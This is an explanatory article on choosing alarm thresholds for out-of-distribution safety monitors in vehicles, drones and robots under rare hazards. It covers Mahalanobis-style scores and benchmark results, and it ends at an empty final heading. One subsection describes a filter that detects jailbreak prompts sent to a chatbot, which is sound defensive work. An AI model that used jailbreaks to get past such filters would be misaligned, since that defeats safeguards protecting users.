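# Setting alarm thresholds for out-of-distribution safety monitors when hazardous events are rare

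## What a safety monitor does and why rare hazards make its threshold hard to set

A safety monitor, or runtime monitor, checks a system while it operates and can reject one of its outputs or trigger a safe action such as braking. Engineers build monitors for cars, aircraft and robots that use neural networks to interpret camera images. Many monitors raise an alarm when a number exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also stops the vehicle unnecessarily more often. To choose a threshold sensibly, an engineer needs to know how many hazards the monitor would miss at each setting, but when a system is already fairly safe, almost nobody has seen enough hazards to find out.

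The check can be a simple rule for older kinds of machine. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit a person. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. It is much harder to write a rule for "the pedestrian detector has overlooked a pedestrian", because often no other component could detect the pedestrian. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute, since networks can be wrong with high confidence. Many monitors therefore check indirectly, by testing whether the network is processing something unlike what it processed when it performed well.

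### From camera image to alarm

When a self-driving car's pedestrian detector processes a camera frame, its intermediate layers turn the frame into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called internal features. Frames with similar content tend to produce similar features. Engineers record the features of many normal frames in advance, and the monitor uses one of several distance formulas to measure how far the new frame's features lie from the recorded ones. The result is a novelty score, which is higher for more unusual features. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback in which the car brakes, pulls over or hands control to a person. The monitor can be built without any examples of hazards, which makes the method attractive but also causes most of its problems.

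Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a complete monitor for a delivery drone. A fairly small language model turns each observation into a list of numbers. This model runs alongside the software that flies the drone, so the features don't come from the flight software itself, but the steps are the same. Their simplest score is the similarity to the closest stored observation from normal flights, with the sign reversed so that a poor match scores high. To set the threshold, they score every stored observation against the others and pick the value that a chosen share of the scores fall below. If that share is 95%, one normal observation in twenty still sets off the alarm.

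After an alarm, the drone keeps several safe plans open while a larger, slower language model assesses whether the anomaly matters and, if it does, picks an alternative such as landing in a field. Sinha and colleagues added this second stage because many anomalies are harmless. Other designs involve a human operator. In the vehicle architecture of *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the operator takes over control and responsibility when the vehicle cannot resolve an alert alone, and the vehicle regains them only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

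### Three things a monitor can look for

"Something looks wrong" can mean several things, which researchers have often conflated. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three targets for monitoring, using the example of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

- A breach of the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the designers specified the system. Position and attitude sensors can show that the aircraft is approaching at the wrong angle, and a plain rule can catch it.
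- An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. An image far brighter than nearly all the training images is an example.
- An out-of-model-scope input, one on which this particular model gives a wrong or unacceptable output, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

The last term comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have different scopes.

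*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates these divisions with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's specified conditions. A rare European sign is within them but appears in only a few training images. The detector may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how its developers configured the training, which is a fault in the model.

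An unfamiliar input can be harmless. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to their runway images, their OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them, though the network was still right on 68%. The network can also fail on familiar inputs. In the uncorrupted test set, it was wrong on 12.7% of all images even though they had passed both the operating-condition check and the OOD check, which is about one in five of the images that passed. The study used a strict standard, counting a detection as wrong unless the predicted and true runway boxes overlapped by at least 70%, so these errors would not necessarily lead to a bad landing. But a dangerous error could pass both checks in the same way.

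It is also unclear where unfamiliarity starts. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Researchers would have to choose the step at which to start calling the photographs OOD. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be graded on the classifier errors they catch, because whether the classifier got a given photograph right is usually a matter of fact.

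Monitors that read a model's internal features are hard to classify in this scheme. Most of the literature calls them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues count them as out-of-model-scope monitors because the features depend on both the input and how the model processes it, so unusual features do not reveal which of the two is at fault. Their classification seems right, though the label matters less than how the monitor is graded.

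The operator of a vehicle fears a hazardous event, which is a situation that leads to harm, or to some defined unsafe state, unless something intervenes. A model error is not always hazardous, since one misclassified frame may do nothing. A hazard can also occur without a model error. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone locates its landing pad perfectly while the building underneath is on fire. In *CUSP*, a study of alarms for off-road robots, Kang and Seo (2026) note that strange terrain can be safe and that familiar terrain can become unsafe through the way the robot and the ground interact. The threshold therefore has to turn the novelty score, which measures strangeness, into a decision about harm.

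### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a vehicle's monitor produces one score for every ten-second window of driving, 360 an hour, and the vehicle meets one hazardous window per 10,000 hours. That is one window in 3.6 million. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of hazardous windows and raises an alarm in 0.1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 hours, the expected counts are these:

| | Hazardous windows | Safe windows | All windows |
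|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 (hits) | 36,000 (false alarms) | 36,009 |
| No alarm | 1 (miss) | 35,963,990 (correct silence) | 35,963,991 |
| Total | 10 | 35,999,990 | 36,000,000 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of hazardous windows in which the monitor raises no alarm. Here it is 10%, so the detection rate is 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe windows in which the monitor raises an alarm. Here it is 0.1%, or one false alarm about every 2.8 hours. The base rate is the share of all windows that are hazardous. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, here 9 in 36,009, or about 0.025%. The monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms for every hazard the vehicle encounters.

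Accuracy is useless for judging a monitor when hazards are this rare. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99997% of windows, compared with 99.9% for the monitor in the table.

If p is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives this formula and concludes that as p shrinks, precision falls towards zero unless F shrinks with p. Better detection barely raises precision. If the vehicle's monitor caught every hazard instead of 90% of them, its precision would rise from 0.025% to 0.028%. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 4 million windows, or one in about 11,000 hours of driving.

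Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit such a detector's usefulness, because a security officer who gets too many soon learns to ignore the alarm. The vehicle's base rate is about 72 times lower than the one in Axelsson's example.

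A monitor with low precision can still be useful, depending on its fallback. If the vehicle only slows slightly and passengers hardly notice, 3,600 slowdowns per hazard may be well worth it. But false alarms that trigger emergency stops on a motorway could well cause crashes.

Moving the threshold changes the detection rate and the false alarm rate together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other over all thresholds, from the point where the monitor never raises an alarm to the point where it always does. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random hazardous window scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers often report AUROC, but it can be badly misleading here because it doesn't depend on the base rate and it averages over false alarm rates too high for any vehicle. If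 the highest acceptable false alarm rate is 0.1%, a monitor that detects no hazards up to that rate and every hazard above it would be useless, yet its AUROC would be 0.999.

### The curse of rarity

The counts in the table depend on assumed rates. On a real vehicle, someone has to measure those rates, which is much easier for the safe column than for the hazardous one.

A thousand hours of ordinary driving contain 360,000 windows and, at the assumed rate, about 360 false alarms. That would fix the false alarm rate to within roughly 10% if the windows were independent. The true margin is wider because one stretch of fog can set off a run of alarms, but more ordinary driving data is easy to get. Engineers don't have to sort out the hazardous windows first, because there are so few that they can count every alarm as false with little error.

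The same thousand hours have about a one in ten chance of containing even one hazard. Observing ten hazards takes about 100,000 hours. If the monitor misses one of those ten, its miss rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to above 40%.

Liu and Feng (2024) named the general problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. The events of interest are so improbable, and the driving environment has so many variables, that nearly all collected data contain very little information about those events. Liu and Feng focus mostly on training, in which a network averages, over a batch of examples, the direction in which each example would adjust its parameters. If only the safety-critical examples provide a useful direction, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the ordinary average is then at least 1/p times that of an average that keeps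 only the rare events' contributions, where p is the rare events' share of the data. For the example vehicle, that is a factor of 3.6 million. The proof assumes that the normal examples' contributions cancel out exactly and that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is rare. Both assumptions hold only roughly, but the factor is so large that the approximation hardly matters.

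The curse affects a miss rate more simply, because a miss rate can't be measured without hazards to count. Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical driving perception, normal cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the standard remedies for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) estimate that a vehicle as safe as a human driver would have to travel about 100 million miles for one fatal crash to be observed. Every improvement to the vehicle makes its remaining hazards rarer, and so makes its monitor harder to test.

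Searching existing logs is of limited help. According to *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), a team at the robotaxi company Waymo picked out 11 kinds of rare scene, such as flocks of birds crossing the road, from 6.4 million miles of driving, and those scenes made up 0.03% of the data. Most of them are presumably harmless. Finding them also involves the same difficulty as monitoring, because rare cases are hard to identify with both few misses and few false alarms (*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, 2025).

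Published tests contain few unsafe examples. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path agrees with its stated reasoning. Its more reliable test set has 91 safe trajectories and 9 unsafe ones. One group of monitors flagged five or six of the nine. Missing one more unsafe trajectory raises the miss rate by 11 percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish a decent monitor from a mediocre one.

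Controlling false alarms does not control misses either. Kang and Seo tested their off-road alarm at five new sites, setting each site's threshold from only two minutes of normal driving and aiming for ten false alarms an hour. The false alarm rates were close to that target, between 7.3 and 12.9 an hour, but the share of hazards caught ranged from 31% at one site to 80% at another. Overall, the alarm missed 57 of 142 hazards, while the best of nine other methods, with the same target, missed 116. Kang and Seo could count these misses because their robot met hazards often, with 142 alongside less than three and a half hours of normal driving. The example vehicle would need about 1.4 million hours to meet as many.

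## Measuring how unusual a network's internal features are

Before a monitor can compute a novelty score, an engineer has to pick a layer, reduce its output to a manageable list of numbers, and choose a distance formula. The best-known method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and much of the later work tries to repair or replace it.

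### Choosing a layer and shrinking its output

Early layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and fine texture, while later layers respond to larger structures and increasingly to whatever helps the network tell its classes apart. Most monitors use the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor improves when it uses earlier layers as well as the penultimate one. The network sorted small photographs into 100 classes. With the penultimate layer alone, the AUROC was 83.5% for far-OOD images, which came from very different datasets such as house numbers and textures, and 79.6% for near-OOD images, which resembled the training photographs. AUROC here measures how well the monitor separates OOD images from normal ones, not hazardous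 cases from safe ones. Adding four earlier layers raised the far-OOD figure to 89.9% but lowered the near-OOD figure to 76.2%. On a vehicle, a dirty lens would presumably show up best in early layers and an unfamiliar type of vehicle in late ones, so no single choice of layers suits both.

Lee and colleagues computed a score at every layer and combined the scores in a weighted sum. In one test, with the threshold set so that 5% of normal images raised an alarm, this increased the share of OOD images detected from 54.5% to 91.5%. However, finding the weights usually requires OOD examples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) avoids the weighted sum for that reason, citing evidence that such tuning biases a detector towards the kind of OOD data used. Lee and colleagues reported that they could tune their method on training data alone and keep its performance, which would suit a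 monitor whose builders have no examples of hazards to tune on.

The output of a convolutional layer also needs shrinking. Such a layer might produce 512 channels, each a 7-by-7 grid covering the image, for a total of 25,088 numbers. Lee and colleagues averaged each channel over its grid, which would reduce these to 512. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to where an object appears in the image, but it can hide small objects, because a rise of 10 in one cell raises the channel's average by only about 0.2. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead recorded each channel's minimum, its maximum and the fraction of cells in which it was active. Of the three, the active fraction did best on far-OOD images in their easier, ten-class test and worst on near-OOD images in their 100-class test, so the choice of summary matters much as the choice of layer does.

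### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the network sorts inputs into classes such as pedestrian, cyclist and car, and write z for an input's list of features. From N normal examples, the engineer computes two things:

- μ_c, the average of z over the examples of class c, for every class.
- S, the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together. All classes share one matrix: S = (1/N) × the sum over all examples of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the example's own class.

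The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

score = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that high values mean normal.

Suppose a layer has only two features and a class has an average of (10, 10). Each feature has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they normally rise and fall together. Points A (13, 13) and B (13, 7) are both at a Euclidean distance of 4.2 from the average, with each feature off by 3. The formula gives A a score of (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. B's score is (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18, because one feature is high while the other is low, which changes the sign of the middle term. If the features followed a Gaussian distribution, 37% of normal inputs would score higher than A, but only about one in 8,100 would score higher than B.

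Lee and colleagues based their argument for Gaussian features on the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities. If every class had Gaussian features with the same covariance, the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form. But many other feature distributions are also compatible with a softmax output, so this doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also gave some evidence that assigning each image to the nearest class average, by this distance, was about as accurate as the network itself.

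Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the shared covariance implausible and looked for another reason why the method works. They wrote the score as a sum of terms y²/λ, one for each principal direction of the data, where y is the input's deviation in that direction and λ is the variance of normal data in it. Even a small deviation can therefore add a lot to the score in a direction where normal data vary little. In the example, the directions are the two diagonals, with variances 9 and 1, so A scores 18/9 = 2 and B scores 18/1 = 18.

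Kamoi and Kobayashi then split the 512 directions of a photograph classifier into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. The nine alone classified photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512, but detected house-number images with an AUROC of only 88.1%. The other 503 classified photographs with only 20.5% accuracy but detected house-number images with an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly better than the full score. This suggests that the score mostly depends on directions that the classifier barely uses, so a high score does not necessarily mean the output is wrong. A version of the score with one overall average and no classes did as well as the original, which is convenient for networks that output a steering angle or a position and have no classes.

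Because the score relies on low-variance directions, it is sensitive to errors in the estimated covariance matrix. A layer with 1,024 features requires estimating 524,800 distinct entries. The matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than features. If there are only somewhat more, the estimated variances in the narrowest directions tend to be too small, and dividing by them inflates the scores of ordinary new inputs. Driving data make this worse because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of video contains far fewer independent examples than frames. Sharing one matrix among all classes helps, as does adding a small constant to every variance (ridge regularisation). In the example, adding 1 would change the variances to 10 and 2, and the scores of A and B to 1.8 and 9. But ridge regularisation mostly reduces the influence of the low-variance directions, where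 Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal.

### Other distances and where they break

**Relative Mahalanobis distance.** Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at near-OOD images and found that these stood out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to every image's score and drowned out the difference. Their fix fits one more Gaussian to all the normal data, ignoring classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

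relative score = min over c of [distance to class c] − [distance to the overall average].

In directions where a class varies as much as the whole dataset does, the two terms cancel. The AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results seem to contradict this because they tested with house numbers, which differ from the training photographs in almost every respect. The score also misses any anomaly that shows only in those cancelled directions. The benefit often shrinks when engineers fine-tune a network that was pre-trained on a large dataset. With one fine-tuned vision transformer, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%.

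**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** The monitor stores the features of many normal inputs and scores a new one by its distance to the k-th closest. The drone monitor of Sinha and colleagues did much the same with k = 1. A larger k prevents a single odd stored example from making everything near it look normal. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it needs a lot of memory. A million stored lists of 1,024 numbers take about 4 gigabytes, while a thousand class averages and one covariance matrix take about 8 megabytes. The method also treats all directions alike, so it can miss a small deviation in a direction where normal data varies little, because normal variation in other directions is much larger.

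**Gaussian mixture density.** Pedestrians by day and by night may form separate clusters, which a single Gaussian fits badly. A mixture model gives each cluster its own weight w, average m and covariance C, and scores an input by how improbable it is:

score = −log of the sum over clusters of w × N(z; m, C),

where N is the Gaussian density. At 1,024 features every cluster would need half a million covariance entries, so engineers first reduce the features to perhaps 20, which need only 210. The standard reduction keeps the directions with the most variance and discards the ones that carried Kamoi and Kobayashi's signal. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report that mixtures have worked in small settings with changes to the network's training, but not so far as an add-on to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A more flexible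 model of density does not automatically help either. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with a neural density model, the AUROC of the relative score fell from 81.0% to 78.3%.

**The residual outside the main subspace.** This score measures how much of an input's deviation from the average lies outside the few directions that account for most of the normal variation: score = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(z − μ)‖, where the columns of P are those main directions and μ is the overall average. ViM, a popular method, combines this residual with a term from the network's outputs. The residual alone does not detect deviations that stay within the main directions, however extreme they are.

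A box abstraction monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature in normal data and raises an alarm if any feature of a new input falls outside its range. This method takes little compute and is easy to inspect and update, but it doesn't account for how features vary together.

The two-feature example shows how differently these methods can score the same input. Suppose both features range from 4 to 16 in normal data, the main direction is the diagonal along which they rise together, and a third point, C, lies at (22, 22).

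| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis score | Residual | Single box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (13, 13) | 4.2 | 2 | 0 | inside |
| B (13, 7) | 4.2 | 18 | 4.2 | inside |
| C (22, 22) | 17.0 | 32 | 0 | outside |

The box misses B and the residual misses C. The Mahalanobis score ranks all three sensibly, but only because the example uses the correct covariance.

Yahiaoui and colleagues reduced the weakness of boxes by splitting each class into clusters and fitting a small box to each. They also replaced the yes-or-no answer with a graded score, either the number of features outside the nearest box or their total distance outside it. When the classifier is unsure, their method averages the score over the classes, weighting each class by its predicted probability. The boxes still depend on extreme values, so one mislabelled example can stretch a box, and small clusters give noisy limits.

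### Scores from the network's output

The simplest alternative ignores internal features and reads only the output. A classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. Two common scores, written so that higher means more unusual, are:

- Softmax score = 1 − the largest class probability.
- Energy = −log of the sum over classes of exp(logit).

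Softmax confidence and the energy score can disagree about how unusual an input is. Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 10 and 2 for one input, and 3 and −5 for another. Its softmax confidence is 99.97% for both, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The energies are about −10 and −3, so the second input is more unusual according to the energy score.

Output scores take almost no computation, but Lee and colleagues point out that an abnormal input can land far from any boundary between classes and so get a confident prediction. Output scores also miss whatever the last layer discards, which according to Kamoi and Kobayashi includes most of what the Mahalanobis score uses. The two kinds of score should therefore complement each other, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that they do. In one test on OOD images of a kind not used for tuning, the AUROC was 68%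 for an output-based method, 72% for the original Mahalanobis method, and 86% for a combination.

### Why the length of the feature list matters

The Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others that are just as accurate. Müller and Hein traced much of this difference to the norm of the feature list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If features were Gaussian, the length of the feature vector would hardly vary. Müller and Hein prove that its squared length concentrates around the sum of the variances plus the squared length of the mean vector. For example, 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 would give a length of about 32, give or take 2%. In several real networks, the length varies far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes. A single covariance matrix then fits no class well, because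 it is too narrow for classes with long feature vectors and too wide for those with short ones.

Müller and Hein found that inputs with longer feature vectors got higher scores whether or not they were OOD, so the score partly measures vector length. The monitor often misses black or single-colour images, which should be easy to catch, because they produce weak activations. This is a concern for vehicles, since a covered or dead camera might produce such an image.

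The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature list by its Euclidean length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. The lists (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction affects the score. On the SwinV2-B network, this more than halved a measure of how far the individual classes' variances depart from the shared one. In tests on 17 kinds of artificial image, including plain colours and noise, the unmodified Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on three networks, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

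Müller and Hein then compared scores on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. They set each threshold so that 5% of normal images raised an alarm, and counted the OOD images that passed without one. The averages were:

| Score | OOD images that raised no alarm |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
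| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Softmax | 52.7% |
| Energy | 53.0% |

Scaling improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best score on 30. Two of the three networks that scaling did not improve were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts, which supports the explanation.

The comparison is broad and the gain is large, but the threshold is far too low for a vehicle. The example vehicle produces 360 scores an hour, so a 5% false alarm rate means 18 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to reach the 0.1% rate assumed earlier would let even more OOD images go undetected.

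### Benchmarks from 2026

Later tests mostly confirm that length scaling helps and that the choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. *MahaVar* (2026), which scores an input by how much its distances to the different classes vary, beat the other Mahalanobis variants on average on every ImageNet network tested, though it did not beat every other kind of score. In its tests of the older methods on ResNet-50, a standard network, scaling cut the share of OOD images that passed from 83.9% to 45.1%. Müller and Hein had found that scaling slightly raised that share on a ResNet-50, from 49.5% to 52.0%. Presumably developers had trained the two networks differently, so an engineer cannot assume that the best score in a published ranking will suit the network in the vehicle.

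The box method of Yahiaoui and colleagues also did well on ResNet-50. On far-OOD images it reached an AUROC of 95.1%, compared with 90.2% for nearest neighbours and 74.3% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. On near-OOD images its best result was 78.6%, slightly above the relative distance's 77.0%. But the comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++, so it is unclear whether boxes are better than the best distance score.

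The hardest of the new image tests comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). Most benchmarks take their OOD images from another source, so a detector may be detecting differences in how the images were collected. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead searched ImageNet's validation set for labelling mistakes and found 655 images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet's labellers had labelled an electric ray.

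They tested 21 scores on eight networks, again with a 5% false alarm rate. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was best on six of the eight, but even the best combination of score and network missed 64.4% of the images. With 655 images, the margin of error is below four percentage points. On NINCO, an earlier benchmark also checked by hand, the most accurate of the eight networks missed 16.9% of the images with its best score. It missed 65.0% of the new images. A detector's published miss rate therefore depends heavily on how closely the OOD examples resemble normal data.

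Another result suggests that the features often contain the missing information. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images to text. When they gave the best network the correct names of all the unfamiliar objects, only 6.0% of the images passed, compared with 51.3% when they used names that a language model had guessed in advance. Builders of a vehicle monitor would also have to rely on guessed names, since they cannot list everything the vehicle will meet.

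### The same score in a language model

The Mahalanobis score needs only a list of features, so it can also be applied to text. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a filter that screens users' prompts before they reach a chatbot. The filter is a small language model trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. It averages the features at its second-to-last layer across all the words and word fragments in a prompt. It then computes the distance from that average to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, using a shared covariance, and takes the smaller distance. The aim is to detect new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards.

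Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 96.1%. The figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although only 1% of the training prompts exceeded the threshold. More than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 3% of alarms would be genuine at the same detection and false alarm rates. The model was also trained on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of what to treat as unusual, which gave it an advantage over a monitor built from normal data alone.

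### Anomalies that leave the features unchanged

Every score in this section depends only on the network's features, so none can distinguish a dangerous scene from a safe one if the network maps both to the same features. Engineers can also remove information when they process the features. Averaging over the image hides small objects, and scaling the feature vector to unit length hides any change that affects only its length. Mahalanobis++ uses this scaling and improves results overall on the image benchmarks, but those benchmarks may contain few anomalies that change only the vector's length.

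Detectors can also miss changes over time, which matters most for networks that control a machine. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a neural network that lands a simulated spacecraft. The detectors read the craft's position, speed, tilt and leg contacts, and in some cases its actions, rather than the network's internal features, but the difficulty is the same. The benchmark fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through further flights.

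Their Mahalanobis detector, which can include the ridge constant described above, had an AUROC of 0.98 when the observed states jumped to a new range, but its average over all nine faults was only 0.65. One of the hard faults delayed each observation by up to ten steps. Each delayed observation is normal on its own, so a score that uses one moment at a time can't detect the delay. Even the best detector reached only 0.70 on this fault. Another hard fault changed the craft's motion only when its main engine fired, and the best result there was 0.64.

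The detector with the highest average, 0.87, learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and scores an input by the smallest error among many sampled predictions. A detector that summarises a moving window of recent states averaged 0.84. Both use context that a single snapshot lacks. The prediction-based detector was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score seen in held-out normal flights. It took an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after a fault began.

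Mittag and colleagues also found that several detectors, including the Mahalanobis one, tended to give later steps higher scores than earlier ones even on flights without any fault. Labelling the later steps of these flights as faulty produced AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68, and 0.81 for the detector that drifted most, even though there was no fault to detect. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight, which lowered that detector's average AUROC across the nine faults from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than chance.

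## How well unusual features predict dangerous failures

A threshold can separate hazardous windows from safe ones only if their scores differ. Suppose the scores of safe windows follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of hazardous windows follow the same curve shifted up by 1. The AUROC is then 0.76, but at the threshold that gives the example vehicle its 0.1% false alarm rate, the monitor catches only 1.8% of hazards. At the threshold that catches 90% of hazards, it raises an alarm in 61% of safe windows, about 220 times an hour. No threshold can catch 90% of hazards at the 0.1% rate unless the shift is at least about 4.4 standard deviations.

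Using a novelty score to detect danger relies on three assumptions, each of which fails often enough to matter: that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual features, that the model makes errors on unfamiliar inputs but not on familiar ones, and that harm comes from the model's errors.

### Even a perfect OOD detector misses errors

Guérin and colleagues tested the link between unfamiliarity and error by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They paired 27 sets of OOD images with each of two networks, giving 54 scenarios, and used the known labels to flag every OOD image and no others. Then they counted how many of the classifier's errors this detector would catch.

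The ideal detector did best on novel objects, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. The classifier is always wrong on those images, so every alarm was justified. But in most of these scenarios the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary test images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of normal ones, or when an attacker had altered them to fool the classifier. Many of its alarms on these altered images were also unnecessary, because the classifier still got the images right.

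The 7% figure probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because these tests contain so many novel images. Suppose instead that one image in 1,000 is novel and the classifier is wrong on 1% of familiar images. Every 1,000 images would then contain about ten errors on familiar images and one on a novel image. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the novel image, missing ten of the eleven errors. Errors on familiar images may be less severe on average, but this isn't guaranteed.

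Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were scored on catching OOD images or classifier errors. A box monitor caught the largest share of classifier errors but not the largest share of OOD images. The benchmark rankings of Mahalanobis++ and competing methods are all based on detecting OOD images, so they may not hold for detecting errors.

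The ResNet used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those images tended to be outliers that stretched the monitor's boxes. When the researchers left misclassified images out of the "normal" data, a simple box monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision. Engineers can easily exclude misclassified examples in the same way when using any novelty score.

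### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfamiliar inputs need not have unusual features. Training teaches a classifier to separate its own classes, but doesn't require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network that told aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

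Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of normal and OOD images to find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the distance formula. Even with OOD images to train on, an advantage no real monitor has, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features. This is slightly too strong, because their classifier can draw only flat boundaries, while the Mahalanobis distance draws curved ones. The conclusion holds for cases like the dogs, where the features of the two groups coincide.

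The distance formula adds errors of its own. When Li and colleagues kept only the principal directions that best revealed a given OOD dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others. This helps explain why Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in low-variance directions, while Ren and colleagues found it in high-variance ones. An engineer who does not know what the hazard will look like cannot know which directions to keep. Larger networks reduce errors only slowly. The largest one tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error from overlapping features on the hardest dataset.

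Li and colleagues want to detect OOD inputs, but some failures to do so are harmless to a vehicle's operator, who is concerned with danger. Developers build networks to ignore irrelevant changes, such as where in the image an object appears, and a monitor doesn't need to report those. A missed input is dangerous when it differs from the training data in a way that matters on the road but never mattered in training, because the network can then make a confident mistake while its features look normal.

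### Monitoring the safety property directly

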